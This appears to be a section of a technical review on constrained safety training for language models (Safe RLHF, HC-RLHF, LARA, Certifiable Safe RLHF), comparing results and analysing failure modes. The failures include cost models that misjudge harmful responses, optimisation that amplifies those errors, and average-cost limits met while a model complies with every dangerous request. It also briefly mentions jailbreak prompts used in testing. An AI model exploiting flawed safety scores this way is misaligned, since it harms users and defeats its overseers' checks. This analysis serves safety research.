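In the practical version, each update to the logarithm of the multiplier uses twice the latest violation minus the previous one. Over many rounds, these updates add up to the accumulated violation plus the latest one, and this extra term works much like the proportional term in Stooke and colleagues' controller. When Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, the optimistic version ended up satisfying the safety constraint, while the standard version's safety got worse. They chose large step sizes to make the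 standard method unstable, so the difference might be smaller with ordinary settings.

### Do trained models meet their limits?

Chittepu and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with their own method, HC-RLHF, on Llama-3.2-3B. Both methods limit a model's average cost, where a lower cost means less harm. HC-RLHF trains against a stricter constraint than the real one by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. It then tests the finished model on prompts it held back from training. If a statistical upper bound on the average cost is above the limit, the method returns no model. The table shows whether the average cost on a separate large test set met each limit.

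| Limit on average cost | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Met | Met |
| −4 | Met | Met |
| −7 | Met | Met |
| −9 | Exceeded | Met |
| −12 | Exceeded | Met |

Each entry comes from a single training run, so the table doesn't give a failure rate for either method. In another experiment, HC-RLHF trained a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, 30 times with a limit of 0 and a permitted failure rate of 10%. None of the models exceeded the limit, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%. Every model passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

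The test's guarantee doesn't require an optimal policy, but it does require independent samples, an average cost that is approximately normally distributed, and the same mix of prompts after deployment as in the test. With 4,000 test responses and a standard deviation of 5, a model needs a measured average cost only about 0.1 below the limit to pass at 90% confidence.

LARA doesn't change the language model's weights. In its main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt and returned the one with the highest value of r − λc. On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, the average cost met the limit at the calibrated multiplier and exceeded it at lower ones. Higher multipliers also kept the average cost within the limit but made the responses less helpful. This selection rule only approximates the reweighting formula, so the theory alone didn't guarantee such a close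 match.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) train with the one-sided penalty that Jain and colleagues analyse, using a fixed weight. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, an optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most ε when the penalty weight is at least R_max/ε. The paper states this result for rewards between −R_max and R_max, but that range would require twice the weight. If the trained policy falls short of the optimum by e, the possible violation grows by e divided by the weight. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate weight by experiment.

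They also tried 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safety training. Their model gave 14 unsafe responses and the Safe RLHF model gave 98. However, they counted unsafe responses with the same cost model that they used to train their own model, so the results may favour their model.

### When the cost model is wrong

A policy can satisfy its constraint according to the cost model and still be harmful. Better optimisation doesn't fix this and can make it worse. Suppose a harmful response should have a cost of 1, but the cost model gives it 0. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the reweighting formula gives that response e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the weight it would have with the correct cost. A response that the reference model almost never gives could then become common.

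Pandit and colleagues measured how often cost models make such mistakes. They compared how two cost models and human experts classified a Safe RLHF model's responses to 1,000 prompts.

| Cost model | Passed as safe | Judged unsafe by experts | Share of passes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 | 8.5% |
| Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 72 | 9.2% |

The shares are similar, but Safe RLHF's cost model rejected at least 628 responses that the experts considered safe. In one example, it marked as unsafe a reply that said picking a lock requires a lockpick and suggested a locksmith. Such errors mainly reduce helpfulness, while accepting harmful responses undermines the safety constraint.

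*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) reports a similar error rate for another model that scores harmlessness. GPT-4 judged about 90% of responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so a policy that always met this threshold could still give some harmful responses.

Training a cost model on comparisons also leaves a score of zero without a fixed meaning, because the usual training loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Safe RLHF adds terms to the loss that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Pandit and colleagues show that the comparisons can outweigh these terms. Five responses give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and in their example this is enough to push a safe response's score above zero.

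HC-RLHF leaves out the extra terms, so its safety test can show that the average score is below zero, but not that zero separates harmless responses from harmful ones.

Evaluations can also differ on whether a constraint has made responses safer. In the LARA experiments, raising λ lowered the harm scores from a separate cost model but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one rating of quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. Their explanation is plausible, but the cost model may also respond to differences that have little to do with harm.

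This kind of error largely disappears when a program can check the constraint directly. Chen and colleagues train language models to turn questions into database queries. One of their constraints is that at least 95% of the queries run, which the database can check. They report training curves that improve and the accuracy of the final models, but not how often the final models violate these constraints.

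### Harmful responses within a safe average

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on average cost allows some harmful responses. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety in expectation rather than for each response.

Learned costs can be negative, so very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If harmless responses have a cost of −10 and harmful ones have a cost of 10, a model can respond harmfully half the time and still meet an average cost limit of 0. Markov's inequality, which limits how often high costs can occur when costs are never negative, doesn't apply.

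The average also covers all prompts, so harmless responses to most of them can offset harmful responses to the rest. Suppose 99% of prompts are routine, and the model gives harmless responses with a cost of −10 each. The other 1% are dangerous requests, and the model complies with all of them, giving responses with a cost of 10 each. Its average cost is −9.8, below a limit of 0, but a user who sends only dangerous requests gets a harmful response every time. HC-RLHF's guarantee doesn't cover this user, whose prompts differ from those in the safety test.

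Setting the cost to 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one would prevent the offsetting. A 1% limit would then apply to the share of responses that are harmful, but this model would still meet it while complying with every dangerous request.
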